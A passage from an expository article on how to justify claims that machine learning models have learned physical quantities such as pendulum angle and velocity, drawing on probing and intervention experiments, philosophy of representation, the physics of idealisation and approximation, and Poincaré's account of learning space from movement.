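# Justifying the physical and spatial representations that machine learning systems learn

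## What a learned physical representation is and what justifying it means

Machine learning systems trained on images, video or other sensor readings turn those readings into internal numbers, which researchers call a representation. Some of these numbers track physical quantities, such as an object's position, distance and speed. A robot may use them to plan its movements, and some physicists hope to find new variables of nature in them. People mean quite different things when they say that a model "has learned" velocity, energy or a law of motion, so justifying such a claim is partly a question for experiment and partly one for philosophy.

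### A camera and a pendulum

Suppose a camera films a rigid rod swinging from a pivot. At 128 by 128 pixels and three colour channels it records 49,152 numbers per frame, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, point out, although two numbers fix the state of the pendulum: the angle $\theta$ of the rod and its angular velocity $\omega$. Neither appears in the recording. They are latent variables, quantities that produce the data but that no sensor records. Without friction, a short law links them:

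$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\omega,\qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt}=-k\sin\theta,$$

where $k$ depends on gravity and on the rod. The picture at any moment depends on $\theta$ alone, so a single frame, for all its 49,152 numbers, leaves the velocity open. Nor is $(\theta,\omega)$ the only possible choice of variables. Chen and colleagues mention kinetic and potential energy as an alternative, which nearly works (the two energies leave open which side of the vertical the rod is on and which way it is going).

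Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, trained a small model on pendulum videos from that collection. The videos are 1,200 simulated one-second clips of the same frictionless pendulum with different starting positions and speeds. The team shrank every frame to 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. The encoder, the part of the network that receives the pixels, turns each frame into 32 numbers, joins the results for two successive frames, and compresses these 64 numbers into two, which form the representation $z$. A second network, the predictor, computes a small change $\delta(z)$, so that $z+\delta(z)$ estimates the representation one frame later.

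The model is trained without angle labels. Its training is self-supervised, which means that it learns from unlabelled data by predicting or matching parts of that data. Chen and colleagues trained their network to output the pixels of the next frames and penalised the squared error. Martini and colleagues instead trained their model, without predicting pixels, to match each past with its own future among the futures in a batch of 1,024 examples. Without the wrong futures in the batch, an encoder could predict its own output perfectly by giving the same two numbers for every frame.

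A world model predicts how a scene will change. Many world models also take an action as input. If the pendulum had a motor at its pivot, the predictor would receive the motor's torque along with $z$, and one could use it for planning. *JEPA-x* (2026) describes a system that runs candidate action sequences forward in the representation and scores the results against an encoded goal. Feeding the predictor its own earlier outputs in this way is called a rollout, and errors accumulate as it proceeds. In the pendulum model, the rollouts kept the right general shape, circling the resting position or going all the way round, but the error in the angle grew substantially. The team later trained other predictors on the same frozen representation, and these did better, so at least part of the error came from the original predictor and not from $z$.

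To test whether $z$ is related to $\theta$ and $\omega$, the team fitted probes, small models that compute a chosen quantity from another model's representation. The simplest, a linear probe, uses only a weighted sum. A very flexible probe can do much of the computation itself, so probes need controls. The probes recovered the angle but not the velocity when the encoder received one frame, and recovered both when it received two. One latent number was not enough to recover either quantity, and the predictive information stopped rising after two. When the two latent numbers are plotted on a plane, the angle varies around the origin and the velocity varies along the radius, up to a rotation and some smooth stretching that the training objective does not fix.

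### Four claims

It is tempting to conclude that this model has learned the physics of the pendulum. That sentence runs together four claims:

- Prediction: the model predicts its data, whether as pixels or as its own future representation.
- Readability: a probe can recover a quantity such as $\theta$ from the model's internal state.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on that quantity, so that changing it inside the model changes the output to match.
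- Scope: the quantity or law holds over a stated domain, for instance all starting angles, or rods of other lengths.

A model can predict well without containing a readable representation of the physical state. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, added noise to the pendulum videos. When every frame had a fresh noise pattern, probes still recovered the angle about as well as a network trained directly on angles from equally noisy frames. When one pattern was frozen for the whole of each clip, the probe's error rose towards that of random guessing as the noise grew stronger. The model is trained to tell the right future from the futures of other clips, and a frozen pattern identifies the clip, so the encoder can meet its objective by encoding the pattern. The points for any one clip still trace an arc that follows the swing, but the arcs no longer line up between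 clips. More data of the same sort does not help. Drawing the wrong candidates from other moments of the same clip did help, because they all share the same frozen pattern and the model cannot use it to tell them apart. The failed model was predicting the noise pattern rather than the pendulum, but a low training loss is not enough to distinguish the two.

Vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, or tokens, can contain readable information that they do not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another run does not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count there.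 The claims therefore do not form a sequence in which each presupposes the one before it.

Only an intervention, a deliberate change made to see what follows, can show directly whether a model uses a representation. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports evidence of such use in three video generators. The experimenters chose random seeds that produced a ball rolling left, then pushed the activations along the direction that a probe had associated with rolling right. This reversed balls in all three models. Asking for rightward motion in the text prompt worked for 30 per cent of the seeds in one model and for 4 per cent or fewer in the other two.

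Even when a model demonstrably uses a quantity, the rule it applies may hold almost nowhere. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on coloured masses oscillating on springs. Every red mass in the training videos was slow (2.2 to 3.0 radians per second) and every blue one fast (5.2 to 6.4). Then they showed the model a red mass moving fast. It could follow the colour and continue the video with the mass moving slowly. Changing the hue while keeping the observed motion fixed shifted the generated frequency, so the model does use colour. The rule that red masses are slow fits every training video, but the frequency of a mass on a spring doesn't depend on its colour.

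The same experiment also bears on whether a model uses the information it has. Wang and colleagues edited four internal coordinates, computing the edit from the desired speed and the mass's position and velocity in the last observed frame. In 85.9 per cent of held-out cases, the edit changed the wrong frequency by 75 to 125 per cent of the amount needed to correct it. In those cases, the model had information about fast motion that it could have used but did not.

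By these standards, the evidence for the pendulum model is good on one-step prediction and readability. Use needs almost no separate evidence, since the predictor receives only the two numbers. There is very little evidence on scope, because the clips show only one rod, without friction, and are shorter than a full small swing. Martini and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that their model got periods or conserved quantities right.

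### Ground truth, and doing without it

A probe's error is the distance between its output and a reference value, which the field calls ground truth. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one definition contrasts direct measurement at ground level with the interpretation of data collected from a distance. The term is now used more loosely. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a purely operational usage in which ground truth is whatever the labellers label, so a human label counts as true because a project has agreed to treat it as true.

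Högberg and colleagues argue that all ground truth is like this to some degree, including measurements, because someone had to decide what to record, with which instrument and in which categories. One of their examples is a classifier of the surface of Mars whose accuracy rose from 74 per cent to 92 per cent when its makers merged 14 terrain types into 5. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

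A simulator's state has a stronger claim to be called ground truth, because the simulated angle produced the pixels with no measurement in between. But it is the truth only about the simulated pendulum, which never slows down. The pendulum collection does not include this state. Its reference angles come from image-processing software run on the rendered frames, and its velocities come from a smooth curve through those angles. The labels therefore contain errors of their own, which are mixed with the probe's errors when the probe is scored against them. The origin of the videos is also easy to get wrong. Gulati and Nemenman call them experimental recordings, but Martini and colleagues, in a paper that both co-authored, state that a simulation generated them. The angle is still not a convention. People chose to record it and chose how, but given those choices, a label can be off by three degrees,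 and comparing it with the simulator's state would show the error.

For some systems no one knows what the reference values would be. Chen and colleagues also filmed a lava lamp, a flame and an air dancer (the moving fabric tube seen outside car dealerships). They could still estimate the number of state variables. If a model's internal states lie on a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of any point grows as $r^d$, so counting neighbours gives $d$. The method gave the right answers for the systems with known dimension. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), which uses a different estimator, likewise found about 2 for a single pendulum and about 4 for a double one, though the first figure drifts towards 3 at some settings. For the lava lamp and the flame, Chen and colleagues could say only that the ranking looked sensible.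 They also rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. They took this assumption from mechanics, and it is much less obviously right for a flame.

They also checked predictions and found pixel error a poor guide, because a rollout that had faded to blank background scored better than a sharp picture with the pendulum slightly out of place. They instead measured how far each predicted step departs from the dynamics learned in the compact state variables. Where known variables allowed a comparison, this measure agreed well with a physical test. But it still checks the model only against itself, and an encoder that represents dust could be perfectly self-consistent. Martini and colleagues list forecasting outside the training conditions among the checks that remain when the true coordinates are unknown. It looks like the most valuable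 of these checks, because a shortcut that works in training may fail under new conditions.

### What "represents" can mean

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels of strictness in how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. On the most permissive usage, any state that carries information about a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage requires information that would serve some goal, in a format that later processing could use, and linear probes test for this. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information. Baker and colleagues think the stricter usages suit different questions, not that they are more correct. But on the most permissive usage, a representation cannot be wrong. For example, an encoder that always output the mirror image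 of the true angle would carry exactly as much information as a correct one.

The argument in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) also depends on error. Landau and Keren accept that engineers call any useful internal encoding a representation, but they object when that usage turns into claims about what the encoding is *about*. Their main example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models become internally similar because they all approximate one underlying reality. Similarity between models is a pattern of covariation, and covariation does not determine what an encoding is about. The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained why. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when she sees a horse in poor light. The correlations are the same whether the state represents dogs and is wrong about the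 horse, or correctly represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so they cannot show which description is right.

The pendulum raises a similar puzzle. With a level, fixed camera, an internal number that tracks the rod's angle from the vertical also tracks the slope of a streak in the image. Tilting the camera by ten degrees changes the slope but not the angle, so we can test which one the number tracks. This kind of experiment can rule out some candidates for what the number represents, but not every alternative.

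One family of answers ties content to function, so that a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate. Neural networks did not evolve, and Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning and a record of success can also confer a function. To show that a network represents velocity in this sense, one would have to find the part that carries the content, show how it contributes to success and failure at a task, and trace how the rest of the network uses it. This adds to the use claim the requirement that mistakes in the internal state should account for mistakes in the output.

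Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, draws on the philosophy of scientific models to ask whether a whole deep learning model represents a target as a scale model represents a bridge. He sets aside the functional sense, in which a state counts as a representation because of what it does in the network. He concludes that the model does represent its target, since its inputs and outputs denote states of a real system, but only as a highly idealised model, most of whose parts have no meaning in terms of the target. Nearly every term in a linear regression stands for something, whereas hardly anything does in a lattice gas, a grid with update rules that physicists have used for fluid flow. Anyone who took the grid for the structure of the fluid would draw false conclusions.

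Duede has two main arguments. The first is that even if each layer transforms the one before, this shows at most that later layers represent earlier ones, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of a painting. The second is that where every unit helps encode everything, a slightly different training run changes what each unit contributes, so a unit has no stable content. This second argument now looks too strong if one extends it from single units to groups of directions. Wang and colleagues trained the same spring model three times, and the runs differed by about 22 percentage points in how often they followed the observed motion. Yet after one rescaling and rotation, edits computed for any run restored the correct motion in the others. Duede's conclusion still holds, since it concerns what one may assume in general without evidence, but researchers can sometimes get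 that evidence for a particular quantity in a particular model.

Some philosophers would object that a model should be judged by its adequacy for a purpose, not by its similarity to the target, a view Duede credits to Wendy Parker (2020). This view has considerable merit. The choice between 5 and 14 kinds of Martian terrain depends on what the mission planners need. An engineer who adapts a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a convenient format and, as Baker and colleagues observe, can ignore whether the original network ever used it. A device that only counts swings does not need $\omega$ in degrees per second.

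Adequacy also needs evidence, and a model is only ever adequate under some range of conditions. The spring model that follows colour is adequate for any purpose that stays within its training videos, but its performance there doesn't reveal that it would fail on the first fast red mass. So someone who asks only for adequacy can give up readability and use but still has to establish scope. In practice, they tend to need use as well, because knowing what a prediction depends on is one of the few ways to guess where the model will stop working before it fails.

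## Idealisations and approximations, and when each is justified

No pendulum ever built exactly obeys the frictionless pendulum law. Physicists still use the law, and they can usually estimate its error and say when to stop using it. Nobody can yet do this for most learned representations, so the physicists' method is worth examining.

Philosophers of science often use "approximation" and "idealisation" interchangeably. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes them by what they refer to. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, the system being studied. An idealisation is a second system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the target inexactly. A clay brick can be an idealisation of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but not how they float.

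### A body falling through air

Norton's example is a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed $v$ obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=g-\mu v,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is a friction coefficient. The solution is

$$v(t)=\frac{g}{\mu}\left(1-e^{-\mu t}\right)=gt-\frac{g\mu t^2}{2}+\frac{g\mu^2t^3}{6}-\dots$$

Early in the fall the first term dominates, so $v=gt$ is an approximation that describes the body in air almost exactly. The same formula is exactly true of an imagined body of the same mass falling in a vacuum, which is an idealisation of the one in air. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the formula describes a different body in each.

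The series also shows that neglecting the next term makes $gt$ too high by a fraction of roughly $\mu t/2$. With $\mu=0.1$ per second, the formula is about 5 per cent too high after one second. After ten seconds it gives 98 metres per second when the true speed is 62, and the predicted speed keeps climbing while the real body's speed levels off. We can check the missing term experimentally by filming falling balls.

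Norton calls moving from the formula to the body in a vacuum "promotion" and the reverse "demotion". Demotion always works, because one can keep the formula and discard the second system, but promotion tends to fail when the second system is supposed to be the limit of an infinite sequence.

### Limits that no system has

A capsule made of a cylinder of radius 1 and length $L$ with a hemisphere on each end has a ratio of surface area to volume of $(2\pi L+4\pi)/(\pi L+4\pi/3)$, which approaches 2 as $L$ grows. An infinitely long cylinder of the same radius has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealisation of a very long capsule.

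A growing sphere, by contrast, does not approach an infinite sphere, because there is no such thing. A sphere consists of the points at one distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another. The sphere's ratio of surface area to volume is $3/r$, which approaches zero as the radius $r$ grows, so zero is a fair approximation for a huge sphere even though no sphere has that ratio.

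A limiting system can also exist but have the wrong properties. If we stretch a sphere in one direction only, it becomes an ever longer ellipsoid, and its shape approaches the same infinite cylinder. But the ratio for the ellipsoids approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36, so using the cylinder's ratio of 2 for a very long ellipsoid would give a value 15 per cent too low.

Norton is mainly concerned with statistical physics, where theorists often let the number of particles go to infinity. One of his cases is a simple model of a crystal, a row of masses joined by springs. Any finite row at rest stays at rest and conserves energy. The equations for an infinite row have an extra solution in which every mass is still until time zero and then begins to move with no cause. This is possible because each mass is pushed by the next one along, and an infinite row always has a next one. The infinite row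 therefore violates determinism and the conservation of energy, which makes it a poor stand-in for a long crystal.

This is why he would demote such idealisations to approximations. Once a physicist has worked out the limiting properties, she already has the approximation. An infinite system with those properties adds nothing to what she knows about the real one, and an infinite system without them would mislead her. The argument seems right, but it applies only to systems that people reach by taking a limit, so it does not cover the body in a vacuum. It also leaves out convenience, since an imaginary system can be much easier to think about than a truncated series.

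### The small-angle pendulum

The pendulum law contains the term $-k\sin\theta$. Textbooks usually replace $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$, and then every swing takes the same time, $T_0=2\pi/\sqrt{k}$, however wide it is. A real pendulum takes longer over wide swings because $\sin\theta$ grows more slowly than $\theta$, which makes the pull back towards the vertical weaker than in the simplified law.

One more term of the series is enough to find out how much longer. Put $\sin\theta\approx\theta-\theta^3/6$, and suppose that the motion is still close to $\theta=a\cos\Omega t$, where the amplitude $a$ is in radians. The cube of a cosine contains three quarters of the same cosine, plus a faster oscillation that we can ignore at this order. The restoring term is then $k(a-a^3/8)\cos\Omega t$, and it has to equal $\Omega^2a\cos\Omega t$. This gives $\Omega^2=k(1-a^2/8)$, and so

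$$T\approx T_0\left(1+\frac{a^2}{16}\right).$$

The constant-period model is off by about 0.2 per cent at an amplitude of 10 degrees and by about 7 per cent at 60 degrees.

An error bound is a figure that the error does not exceed, and the domain of validity is the range of conditions over which the bound holds. The constant-period model keeps the error in the period within 1 per cent for amplitudes up to about 23 degrees, and within 0.1 per cent up to about 7 degrees. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss the same substitution of $\theta$ for $\sin\theta$ and point out that although the purpose determines how much error is acceptable, the size of the error is a fact about the world.

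A model is an idealisation or an approximation only with respect to a particular quantity, which should be named. At 60 degrees, the simplified law overstates the restoring force by 21 per cent. The error in the period is about a third of that, because the rod spends only part of each swing near its extremes. Predictions of position are less accurate because the timing error accumulates. For swings of 60 degrees, the constant-period model is half a cycle out after about seven swings and puts the rod on the wrong side of the vertical. At 10 degrees, this takes about 260 swings. One-second clips like those of Martini and colleagues are too short to show such an error, but longer tests can, such as measuring the period of pendulums that a video model generates.

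The correction is also accurate only over a limited range. At an amplitude of 150 degrees, it gives a 43 per cent increase in the period, but the true increase is 76 per cent.

Replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ in the law of this rod is an approximation in Norton's terms. It can be promoted to an idealisation because other systems obey the simplified law. These include a mass on an ideal spring and the pendulum that Christiaan Huygens designed in the seventeenth century, in which curved cheeks beside the cord make the bob follow a cycloid instead of a circle.

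### Putting the complications back

The usual defence of such simplifications comes from the philosopher Ernan McMullin's 1985 account of what he called Galilean idealisation. Bakshi (2022) sets out McMullin's scheme in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*. In construct idealisation, the scientist simplifies the model, either by distorting or omitting features that matter or by temporarily leaving some features unspecified. In causal idealisation, she simplifies the situation itself, as Galileo did when he studied one cause at a time before combining them. McMullin thought that putting the complications back gives scientists reason to trust a good model. This is easy for the falling body, where one only has to restore $\mu$. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, the electron obeyed Newtonian mechanics. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity, and the improved model yielded fine details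 of the hydrogen spectrum while agreeing with Bohr's wherever the electron moves slowly compared with light.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean idealisation, minimalist idealisation and the use of multiple models. Galilean idealisation distorts a problem to make it tractable, in the expectation that someone will later remove the distortion. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference. For example, a common explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, assumes that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they did not, so making the assumption is a way to say that collisions are irrelevant. With multiple models, scientists keep several incompatible models of one system for different jobs. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg's *Idealization* (2014) argues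 that each kind has its own justification. Walmsley's *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* (2018) objects that Weisberg's minimalist kind is too minimal and that his account of multiple models gets ensemble modelling wrong.

A deeper objection is that many distortions cannot be removed one at a time. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, gives the example of a model of eiders, Arctic ducks that dive for mussels. The ducks dive most at the start and end of their foraging cycle, when the currents are strong and diving gains the least energy. Heath and colleagues explained this in 2010 with a model that finds the schedule of diving and resting that gains the most energy over a tidal cycle, given how slowly a duck digests. The predicted schedule fitted the observed one well. But to treat the best schedule as the one that evolution would produce,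 models of this type assume an infinite population, asexual reproduction and offspring identical to their parents. These assumptions distort natural selection, the very process that is meant to explain the ducks' behaviour. The assumption of an infinite population cannot be removed on its own, because the model's statistical theorems depend on it. Rice concludes that such a model is a distortion as a whole. He would justify its use by universality, the fact that systems made of very different parts can show the same large-scale behaviour.

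Luo and Chua accept that some assumptions cannot easily be removed, but deny that this makes the model impossible to check. They argue that the critics require comparison with a complete and undistorted description of the world, which nobody has. They think it is enough to show that the idealised model comes close, in the respects that matter, to something more realistic, which may be another model built on different assumptions. For example, the first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later derived singularities without it.

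The more realistic item may also be a series of measurements. Justification then depends on the pattern in the residuals (the differences between prediction and observation) and on whether they shrink as people refine the model. Newton's law of gravitation seemed at first to give only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. Alexis Clairaut carried the calculation one order further and recovered the rest. The error came from the approximation rather than the law, which the size of the residual alone could not have shown.

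Some of Luo and Chua's evidence is weaker. They say the Ising model, a grid of interacting magnets, did better than older theories on a quantity for which experiments suggested 4.2. The older theories gave 3 and the Ising calculation gave 5.2, which is only slightly closer. The later improvement they also report is much better evidence.

The reply answers Rice on whether we may trust a model's predictions. It does less to answer his question about explanation, since a model can have small residuals and still misdescribe the cause. But universality needs checking too, because showing that the ducks, or the fluid, belong to the class of systems that share the behaviour again requires comparing the model with other models and with measurements. Rice's problem clearly applies to a trained network, which has millions of weights, none of which alone amounts to the assumption of no friction. Justifying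 a network therefore depends mostly on residuals.

### What perception systems leave out

Systems that estimate depth, shape or motion from images rely on a few idealisations. Engineers write some of them into the software, and others come from the training data, especially when a simulator produced the images.

| Idealisation | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | Distances within an object never change, so six numbers fix where it is and how it is turned | Bending, cloth, liquids, breakage |
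| Pinhole camera | All light enters through one point, so a point at sideways position $X$ and depth $Z$ appears at $x=fX/Z$, where $f$ is the focal length | Lens distortion, focus, motion blur |
| Opaque matte surfaces | Surfaces let no light through and look equally bright from every side | Highlights, mirrors, glass, smoke |
| Static scene | Only the camera moves between frames | People, traffic, moving shadows |
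| Independent noise | The error in one pixel or frame is unrelated to the error in any other | Fixed sensor patterns, flicker, calibration errors |

The pinhole camera resembles the falling body because the main effect it leaves out, lens distortion, can often be described with a small parameter. Many lenses move an image point outwards or inwards, scaling its distance $r$ from the centre of the picture by a factor close to $1+\kappa r^2$. An engineer can measure $\kappa$ with a chessboard pattern and put the term back. Narrowing a real hole eventually blurs the picture through diffraction, whereas the picture would keep getting sharper if light travelled only in straight rays. A hole of zero width lets in no light. By Norton's standard, the projection formula is therefore an approximation about real cameras, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a description of an actual camera with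 a point-sized hole.

A moving object in a supposedly static scene can cause an error of any size. Suppose a camera moves sideways by a distance $B$ between two frames. A stationary point shifts in the image by $d=fB/Z$, so the system calculates depth as $Z=fB/d$. If the object itself moves by $m$ in the same direction, the shift is only $f(B-m)/Z$, and the calculated depth becomes

$$Z\,\frac{B}{B-m}.$$

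Suppose a camera moves 10 centimetres and a pedestrian 4 metres away moves 5 centimetres in the same direction. A method that assumes the scene is static will estimate the pedestrian's distance as 8 metres. The two frames alone can't reveal the error, because a stationary person twice as far away and twice as tall would produce the same shift and outline. If the pedestrian keeps pace with the camera, the estimated distance is infinite.

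Independent noise is the least visible item on the list, and it mostly affects how confident people are. The average of $N$ independent readings, each with a typical error $\sigma$, has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If every pair of errors has a correlation $\rho$, the figure is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}},$$

which never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. With 100 readings and a correlation of only 0.1, the error is $0.33\sigma$, more than three times what the independence assumption gives. The frozen noise in Gulati and Nemenman's pendulum clips is the extreme case, $\rho=1$, in which averaging over frames removes nothing.

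With mirrors and glass, there is no small neglected parameter to restore. A flat mirror sends light to the camera as if it came from objects behind the mirror, so the depth error is as large as the distance from the mirror to whatever it reflects. Treating an object as a rigid body with a small correction works for a steel rod, which bends so little that the correction hardly matters, but makes no sense for a towel.

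Norton's distinction is useful again when the training images come from a simulator. A simulator that renders rigid, matte objects through a perfect pinhole is an idealisation that someone has built. A network can learn to describe that system very accurately and still describe a real kitchen badly. Its error in the kitchen comes both from what it failed to learn about the simulator and from what the simulator leaves out. A test on new simulated images measures only the first source of error.

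### How a false representation can be justified

The pendulum suggests a general argument:

1. People use a representation to reach particular conclusions, and their purpose sets how much error those conclusions may contain.
2. A false assumption makes a conclusion less reliable only through the error that it causes in that conclusion.
3. For some false assumptions, theory or measurement puts a bound on this error over a range of conditions.
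4. In the case at hand, the conditions lie within that range and the bound is below the tolerance.
5. So there is good reason to rely on the representation for those conclusions, even though part of what it implies about the target is false.

McMullin would have resisted the second premise. He held that if scientists correct a model in ways that no theory supports, the model stays suspect however well it predicts. Luo and Chua answer with quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons. In 1949 Freeman Dyson justified his method of calculating with the theory by the method's success, without proving that the series converged, and physicists could not explain why such methods work until the 1970s. They presumably had good reason to trust the theory before then. The premise therefore looks right for prediction, but it is doubtful for explanation, because a model with a false assumption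 can give the right number and the wrong cause.

Learned models are more likely to fail on the third and fourth premises. Wang and colleagues' spring model, for example, contains the rule that red masses are slow. As the argument implies, someone can justifiably rely on this rule for videos like the training ones. But no fuller theory gives the rule's error, so we can bound it only for conditions that someone has tested. By contrast, the pendulum formula's $a^2/16$ term comes from a fuller law that includes what the simple one leaves out, so we can calculate the error at 40 degrees without timing a swing at that angle.

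### Are trained networks idealised models?

Duede answers yes, as does Emily Sullivan, whose work on this question has drawn the most replies. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan argues that our understanding of the world through a network is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than by the network's complexity and opacity. She has since compared networks to toy models, such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model, in which mild preferences about neighbours produce segregation. The comparison relies on the view, defended by James Nguyen in *It's not a game*, that a very simple model can be accurate without resembling its target, provided that people interpret it properly.

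The spring model is a fair test of Sullivan's claim about opacity. If we could read every step of its computation, we would learn that it uses colour, but not that colour has nothing to do with the frequency of a real spring. To learn that, we would need either mechanics or an example of a red mass that oscillates fast. So far Sullivan is right. But we would also learn from the network's computation which experiment to run, which helps a lot when there are thousands of possible shortcuts. Opacity therefore matters more than her argument allows, at least for someone trying to find the limits of a model's domain.

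The comparison with toy models is weaker, because Schelling knew what he was leaving out. Weisberg defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion, and nobody intended the colour rule. Norton's definition doesn't require intention, so one could use it to count the rule as an idealisation by saying that the network describes an imaginary world in which red masses are slow. But calling the rule an idealisation would not offer the reassurance it does in physics, where whoever makes the simplification can usually say what it was.

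Kieval (2026) similarly argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that scientists who use a toy model assign its parts to features of the target and reason from one to the other, whereas users of a generic network normally just read off the prediction. Kieval adds that probes and internal edits do not make up for this, because they explain the network and not the target. This is slightly overstated, since an internal edit can suggest an experiment on the real system.

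Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. Jensen holds that networks find real dependencies in the data, and that the uncertainty is about the causal mechanism behind them. She would class networks with phenomenological models, which capture a regularity without explaining it. The colour rule fits Jensen's description better than Sullivan's. Colour did predict frequency in those videos, and the missing fact was that the experimenters had arranged the correlation.

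Kieval proposes building theory into the network's architecture. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has components that push its estimated distances towards obeying the triangle inequality, and this gives some reason to think that what it learns reflects real geometry. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, find that people who build machine learning models mostly pay little attention to the theory of the field concerned, so few current networks would have this kind of justification. The triangle inequality is an unusually safe constraint, because it holds for all distances in ordinary space. Most physical constraints one might build in are idealisations. A pendulum with friction, for example, does not conserve its energy. If it loses 1 per cent of its energy on each swing, it has lost half after about 70 swings, and a network that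 must hold the energy constant will be badly wrong by then, however much film it has trained on.

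## How a concept of space can be learned from sensing and moving

Engineers who build the triangle inequality into a network already know what distance is. A learner that starts without any geometry has to learn this, and it is not obvious how it could do so from its sensor readings. A camera's pixels change when an object moves, when the object changes colour and when the camera moves. Anyone who already has the concept of space can easily tell these cases apart. The mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a being without the concept could do so, and roboticists have since tried his answer on simulated machines.

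### Changes that a movement can undo

Poincaré begins his argument in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) by claiming that no single sensation is spatial. The image on the retina is flat, has edges and is much sharper in the middle than near the rim, whereas geometric space has three dimensions, no edges and no special point. We sense depth through the muscular efforts of focusing each eye and turning both eyes inwards, and we count depth as a single dimension because the two efforts always agree. Poincaré thought that a being raised where complicated optical media made these efforts vary independently would give visual space four dimensions.

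The positive part of the argument runs as follows:

1. Some changes in a being's impressions accompany its own voluntary movements, and others happen while it keeps still.
2. A movement can undo some of the changes that happen by themselves. If an object slides to the left, the eye can follow it and restore the earlier image. If the object turns from red to blue, no movement brings back the red.
3. A change that some movement can undo is a displacement. Any other is a change of state.
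4. Two displacements are the same if the same movement undoes both, even if the objects look completely different.
5. One displacement followed by another makes a further displacement, so displacements form what mathematicians call a group.
6. Geometry is the theory of this group. A being can therefore arrive at geometry without having a concept of space beforehand, although Poincaré did think that the mind brings the general idea of a group with it.

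A being that never moved therefore could not learn to tell a change of place from a change of state. (Researchers can read map coordinates from language models, which never move, but those models learn from the writings of people who do.) Poincaré also concluded that there would be no geometry without solid bodies, since none of our movements can restore our original impressions of a body that changes shape as it moves.

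In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) restate the idea in terms of redundancy. They call a change spatial if either the agent or its surroundings could have produced it. They add that no change in the surroundings can mimic a change in the sensitivity of one of the agent's sensors. This is true when the sensitivity of one sensor among many changes, but not when the sensitivity of a whole camera does. If the lights in a room dim evenly, the camera can restore the original pixel values by lengthening its exposure, so the dimming counts as a displacement by Poincaré's definition.

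We can count the extra dimension with a method from David Philipona, Kevin O'Regan and Jean-Pierre Nadal's *Is There Something Out There?* (2003). They showed that an agent can, under certain conditions, estimate the dimension of space from its readings and motor commands alone, and Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, credit this result with launching their own research. Let $b$ be the number of independent ways in which the readings vary when only the body moves, $e$ the number when only the surroundings change, and $t$ the number when both do. Changes that either side could produce appear in both $b$ and $e$ but only once in $t$, so their number is

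$$d=b+e-t.$$

A camera on a cart can roll in two directions and turn, so $b=3$. An object on the same floor can move in the same ways and also change colour, so $e=4$. When both move, the readings depend only on their relative position and angle and on the colour, so $t=4$. This gives $d=3$, which is correct for a plane, where things can move in two directions and turn. If the camera's exposure is adjustable and the lights can be dimmed, then $b=4$, $e=5$ and $t=5$, which gives $d=4$, one dimension too many. A careful agent might notice that turning and then rolling differs from rolling and then turning, whereas changing the exposure before or after either movement gives the same result. An agent that only slides along a line can't use order to tell movement from exposure. The simulations described below avoid the problem because their agents have no exposure setting.

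### Which bodies count as rigid

The argument needs bodies that keep their shape, but treating any real body as rigid is an idealisation, and much depends on which bodies we treat this way. In *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), the physicist Hermann Helmholtz tried to explain to non-mathematicians what follows from the existence of consistent geometries with axioms other than Euclid's, using the world in a convex mirror as one example.

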